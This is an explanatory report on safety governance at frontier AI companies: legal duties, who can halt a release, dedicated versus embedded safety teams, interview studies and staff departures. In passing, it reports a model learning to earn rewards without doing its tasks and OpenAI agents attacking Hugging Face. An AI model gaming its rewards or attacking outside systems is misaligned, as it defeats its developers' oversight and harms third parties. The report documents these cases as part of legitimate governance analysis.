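California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company reviews risk assessments and protections before it releases a model or uses one extensively internally, and which governance practices make sure it follows the framework. The law does not require the company to name a person, set a budget or report how many people do the work. It does require an anonymous channel for employees who believe the company is creating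 a catastrophic danger or breaking the law, with monthly updates to whoever made the report. Because someone has to run this channel, it is one of the few safety functions that SB 53 creates directly.

SB 53 also requires developers to review the framework at least once a year and to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. If a company's framework named the council that approves releases, and the company later abolished the council, it would probably have to explain the change publicly. A company that never named a council would have nothing to amend, so the rule may encourage vague frameworks, though these also attract criticism from groups such as the institute.

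New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions on these points. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, who checks whether the developer has complied with its framework and the law. An auditor could ask who reviewed a risk assessment and whether that person had time to read it. The answers would be more useful than a staff total, but because the audit is of compliance, a thinly staffed company could pass if it had promised little.

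The Chinese commitments, which Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have signed, come closest to requiring a safety team as such. A separate Chinese standard on AI risk management, also voluntary, assesses whether senior leaders assign defined responsibilities and provide sufficient resources. Companies are not expected to publish staff numbers under either document.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the newest of these documents and has the least legal force. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it does not oblige a company to name anyone, fund anything or publish its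 staffing. If the companies keep to it, the board committee would at least be an identifiable group responsible for oversight, but they could set up the committee and hire the auditor without adding anyone to their safety teams.

### Who can stop a release

Companies write their own frameworks under these duties. The Future of Life Institute compared the frameworks on who decides to release a model and who can reverse that decision.

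| Company | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | unclear, though some decisions need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | the board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | "the appropriate governance function" | no body named |
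| Meta | Chief AI Officer, with the Director of Alignment and Risk | board oversees, but its power over releases is not specified |
| xAI | not stated | no body named |

The institute found it unclear "which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership" at Google DeepMind. In its framework, the company promises that responsibilities are clearly defined and allocated "across all levels of the organization", wording close to the EU Code's, but it doesn't assign them to any role. Someone at the company evidently makes deployment decisions, since it keeps releasing models, but the framework doesn't identify who. Google DeepMind also told the institute that it had fully implemented the framework, which can be true even though the framework doesn't identify the decision-maker.

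Most of the other companies would struggle to pass a test of independence from executives. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer approves releases and is also supposed to make sure that the Director of Alignment and Risk has enough staff, money and computing power. So one executive decides on launches and also controls the budget of the person who assesses their risks. Under xAI's framework, a model's expected benefits could outweigh a risk found in testing, but the framework does not specify who would weigh them. Google DeepMind differs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta mainly in not naming the executives who decide.

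OpenAI comes closest to passing, because a committee of its board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The institute's reviewers still object that executives can override the Safety Advisory Group, which examines the evidence but only gives advice. The board committee could step in, but it depends on what others tell it, and directors are unlikely to follow every test result in the week before a launch.

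Anthropic's approval rules depend on the reason for going ahead. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. It is unclear whether the board or the Trust could veto the decision at that stage. But if a major reason for proceeding is that competitors already pose most of the danger, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This puts the strongest check on the argument that a company in a race will find most tempting. The Responsible Scaling Officer is also responsible for making sure the policy has enough resources, so Anthropic has one named person for two of the EU Code's duties.

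The right to stop a release matters less if no rule requires anyone to use it. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause unilaterally when a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The people in the table may have kept their formal authority but lost a rule they could have cited to a colleague who wanted to launch.

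Companies may also use a model widely before anyone approves its release. OpenAI told the institute that many of its teams were already using its latest model before outside testers finished their safety tests. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring developers to describe how they decide on extensive internal use.

Anthropic gives several examples of stopping work before a release. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. After the July disclosure it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. Anthropic credited its security team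 with directing April's company-wide security effort but did not otherwise say who made these decisions. The decisions are still better evidence of authority than a clause in a framework, because each one delayed something the company wanted.

Junior staff can hold some of this authority too. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer than they should have been. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. This limits what reviewers may decide, but it would not show up in their headcount or team name.

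## What interviews and departing staff say about dedicated and embedded safety work

People who have done safety work can describe whether colleagues listen to them in an ordinary week, which a framework can't show even if it specifies who may stop a release. Much of what they say bears on a long-running argument about whether safety staff should work in a dedicated team, which is a separate team whose main task is safety, or be embedded in research or product teams. Companies that dissolve a dedicated team usually say they are embedding its work.

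### The argument for embedding

When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, it said it would integrate the team's work more deeply into its research teams, a change that had begun weeks earlier. According to Axios, Google and Meta had also defended their own reorganisations by arguing that safety work should happen throughout the company and not in a silo. OpenAI returned to the argument in July 2026, when Mark Chen put the safety teams under a research executive to give them an earlier say in decisions. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) counts this as the second such merger in less than two years, which suggests that the first did not last.

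The argument for embedding safety specialists in research teams is usually underrated. A specialist who works beside the people training a model can hear about a risky new method as soon as someone suggests it, when it is still easy to drop. A separate team may not hear about it until the model is finished and the launch date is set. Google's responsibility staff made this point in 2026, when they objected to leaving DeepMind and some asked to join research groups instead.

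Colleagues can also ignore a separate team, or treat its existence as a reason not to think about safety themselves. And a small team can't look at everything. The invented company's 40 evaluators could not follow the daily decisions of 5,000 people, and most of those decisions never reach a formal review.

Research on other dangerous industries gives the argument some support. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, draws on studies of "high-reliability organizations". Their working practices, such as taking seriously what staff learn from running the system, sometimes keep them safe even though parts of their equipment are unreliable.

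### The argument for a dedicated team

The same paper also contains a reply. A company's culture influences which precautions its staff think of and feel entitled to take, but someone still has to run the test or write the filter, and an engineer whose manager wants the product out by Friday may not get round to it.

Critics told Axios that a dedicated team is the best way to get safety work resources and a say in the company's decisions. A team has a budget, and a manager who can complain when someone cuts it. It can also compare risks that specialists in separate groups might each see only in part. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, feared that OpenAI would lose this ability after the reported breakup of Preparedness.

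Outsiders can also roughly check on a dedicated team by asking who leads it and noticing when it disappears. With embedded work, they have little to go on except the company's description of its own habits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on "risk culture", and eight of them got 10 percent or less. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, scored highest at 75 percent. Its framework describes making caution part of engineers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early signs of risk, and holding regular safety drills. The scores rate only what companies say in their frameworks. xAI got 50 percent, partly for saying that it might survey its employees, and a few months later the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

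Superalignment, the critics' favourite example, doesn't fit their argument very well. Although it was a dedicated team, it reportedly never came close to getting the computing power that OpenAI had promised it. Having a team did make the shortfall visible. If OpenAI had spread the same 20 or so researchers across the company from the start, there would have been no promise to measure the shortfall against, and the press probably wouldn't have reported it.

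A company can also embed safety work across its teams and centralise the decisions. In 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. A central committee could keep an overview of all the risks even with specialists spread across the company, as long as they send it their evidence. Agarwal left in July 2026, and it is unclear whether she was still chair.

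### Three interview studies

Researchers have tested parts of this argument by interviewing staff. In *Owning Ethics*, the first of the main studies, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed people responsible for ethics at technology companies. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, and Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, asked more directly whether such staff could change products.

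| Study | Interviews | Who took part | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | mostly team leaders and senior staff with some responsibility for ethics | companies with over 1,000 employees and a sizeable presence in California |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | mostly current or former responsible AI staff, plus four people in machine learning without that focus | technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees |
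| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 | engineers, product managers and researchers doing applied ethics work | eight companies with 300 to 300,000 employees |

All three studies cover responsible AI staff, not alignment researchers. Ahlawat and colleagues left out anyone who did research without working with product teams, so most members of Superalignment would not have qualified. They conducted their interviews from February to July 2023, before most companies had a frontier safety framework.

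The samples are small and self-selected. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews. Many of those who refused cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics teams embedded in product or engineering divisions knew more about upcoming products than separate teams did, and could plan their work around the riskiest ones. One interviewee had worked on a separate team with its own engineers, designers and product managers (the people who decide what a product does and when it ships). The team had no product, so its members had to search the company for one to work on. Ali and colleagues heard that advice could shape a product if it came at the design stage, but that there was a scramble when product teams asked for it just before a launch.

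Being close to the product did not give staff the power to change it. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. An applied scientist who joined a major launch three months before the deadline was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had clear ethics guidelines and release procedures. Another participant's team had built a fairness measure into the system their company used to compare versions of a product. Every engineer running a comparison could see the result, but could also ignore it.

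Formal reviews helped more. At some of the eight companies, product teams had to document a new product's risks and get named reviewers to approve each stage of its release. One ethics team began with voluntary reviews and spent its time "banging on virtual doors" until the company's leaders made the reviews compulsory. Compulsory reviews gave ethics staff more bargaining power, though product teams still resisted. Reviewers could work in a separate team or among the engineers, so the requirement and the leaders' support probably mattered more than the reviewers' place in the company. Only a small minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described such a formal process.

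Without one, ethics staff had to persuade people. An intern at a large technology company said his job was to prove that slowing the spread of harmful content would save more money than it cost. He never saw evidence that strong. A doctoral student who had worked at several companies avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

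Embedding has a drawback that company statements leave out. Someone who depends on a product team's goodwill learns to raise the problems that team already cares about. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", meaning work on little beyond the problems that regulators might punish or customers might notice. Metcalf and colleagues warned in 2019 that companies could absorb ethics into their existing way of thinking, in which every problem has a technical solution and the market decides which solutions are good. A separate team might resist this for longer, but it would still depend on the same executives for its budget.

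Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large technology company, whom they call Siva, who in effect defended embedding. He had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that small teams could not audit every product, and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He denied ever having noticed an ethics problem close to a launch, though academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. His point about small teams is hard to answer, but the criticism suggests that a product team's standards can miss a problem that people outside the company can see. Siva knew that the fairness team existed, but when Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers at big technology firms, only one of the six who replied had heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

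Frequent reorganisation hurt staff in both dedicated and embedded safety work. The intern had three managers in three months and couldn't find out which projects his team had already tried. People who rely on personal relationships lose them when a company reorganises its teams. ETV Bharat reported in August 2026 that some OpenAI employees saw the company's repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability.

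Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about where in the hierarchy ethics belonged. Some companies might put it under an executive who handles internal matters, such as the chief technical officer, and others under one who handles external matters, such as the chief lawyer. Google and OpenAI made opposite choices in the summer of 2026, when Google moved its responsibility team to global affairs and OpenAI moved its safety teams into research.

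The findings about deadlines and authority probably also apply to evaluators and safeguards engineers, who work to launch dates too. They may apply less to alignment researchers, because much of their work is not tied to a launch and some of them have been very senior. Ilya Sutskever, for example, was both OpenAI's chief scientist and a leader of Superalignment. There appears to be no comparable interview study of alignment or evaluation staff, even from 2025 or 2026, so the nearest substitute is the accounts of people who have left.

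### What people who left have said

Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with Sutskever, had more direct knowledge than anyone else who left. After resigning in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then wrote that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. Leike's complaint was about priorities while his team was still separate. It is good evidence that OpenAI gave the work less support than the team's leaders thought it needed, but little evidence of whether embedding the work made things worse.

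Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, treats the resignations as evidence that the company had given up on safety. He argues that people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic would leave only if this were clear, because OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on the problem. He rejects the idea that the work had become obsolete, because Leike and Sutskever could have moved to equally prestigious jobs making OpenAI's models more capable.

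The weak point is the premise that nowhere else was as good. Leike went to Anthropic, as did John Schulman a few months later, and Sutskever founded his own company. People who leave one AI company for another show which they prefer. That preference could mean that OpenAI had abandoned safety, that it was doing somewhat less than a competitor, or that the competitor made a better offer.

Miles Brundage's departure in October 2024 was much friendlier. He wanted to publish freely and be more independent, and wrote that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much", though he thought some limits were reasonable. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI, and doubted that OpenAI's leaders would disagree. Obsolete quoted a social media user who saw the departure more negatively and concluded that Brundage had seen that executives weren't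 listening, though Brundage himself did not say this.

His farewell message is more useful as evidence about embedding. OpenAI was distributing his AGI Readiness staff among other teams, and he was arranging for some of their projects to go to Mission Alignment. OpenAI disbanded that team too, about 16 months later. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew. It is unclear whether that included the AGI Readiness projects or whether anyone took them over. Even when a company accurately says it has distributed a team's staff among other teams, outsiders can't tell from that whether the work will continue the following year.

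Brundage also told his colleagues that people nearly always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns. Ali and colleagues' interviewees described raising concerns as a real risk to their careers, and one had left a job because he expected to become a whistleblower with no protection. Both views may be right, because Brundage was a senior adviser who spoke to executives and the board, and a junior engineer in a product team has no such audience.

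Staff who left in 2026 had more varied complaints. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, wrote that he had constantly felt pressure "to set aside what matters most". He felt this pressure even though his team was dedicated to safety and his employer is known for it. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought would give the company strong reasons to break its own rules. Neither complaint was about where safety staff were placed in the company.

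Some departures are impossible to judge from outside, and a departure alone doesn't show what the person thought of the company's safety work. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026 over an allegation of sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about its safeguards against child exploitation. Axios, citing the Financial Times, reported that Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in August after less than a year.

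Public accounts can also mislead because of who gives them. Suppose the invented company embeds its 40 evaluators, and 30 of them think the change was an improvement. If five of the ten who disagree resign and write about it, and the others say nothing publicly, every public account will be negative even though three-quarters of the evaluators welcomed the change.

Confidentiality biases this evidence in the other direction. Until the practice became public in May 2024, OpenAI made departing staff sign lifetime agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares, which were often most of their pay. We therefore can't infer anything from the silence of people who left before then. Obsolete gives another reason for keeping quiet, that a public attack may discourage other safety-minded people from joining a company that needs them.

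Staff who stayed have said much less in public. Chen, Brockman and Altman defended OpenAI's arrangements, but they ran the company. The best defence from someone less senior is that of the applied scientist whom Ahlawat and colleagues quoted on the three-month deadline. This person was frustrated that product teams cut corners to move faster, but thought product managers should make the final decision because they also had to consider cost and usefulness. Several others in the study also saw their job as supplying good information for someone else's decision. That view is reasonable when the issue is fairness in a consumer product. It is harder to accept for a model that might help someone build a weapon, because the people most at risk aren't the customers whose needs a product manager weighs.

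### Safety outcomes under each arrangement

No published study appears to compare the safety of AI systems built under dedicated and embedded arrangements. The interviews show how much influence staff felt they had, not how safe the systems were. A comparison would need data such as how many serious faults staff caught before release and how many they missed. Companies publish little about either, and Metcalf and colleagues noted that companies rarely discuss products they decided not to launch.

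Reorganisations don't make good experiments either. OpenAI moved its safety teams into research the same month its agents attacked Hugging Face, and changed its models and security afterwards. If its next models behave better or worse, nobody will be able to say how much of the difference came from the new reporting line.

The closest thing to a controlled test is *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), in which teams of AI agents, rather than staff, write software that has to balance safety against business results. Some teams have a designated reviewer for each coder, and in others the coders review one another's work. The instructions also vary between teams. In one version every coder is personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and in another coders must pass any concern to the agent managing the project. A further version combines a written safety target with a safety lead who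 has the power to enforce it. Companies argue about similar arrangements, but an agent doesn't risk losing a promotion by delaying a launch, and the interviews suggest that this risk is a large part of the problem for people.
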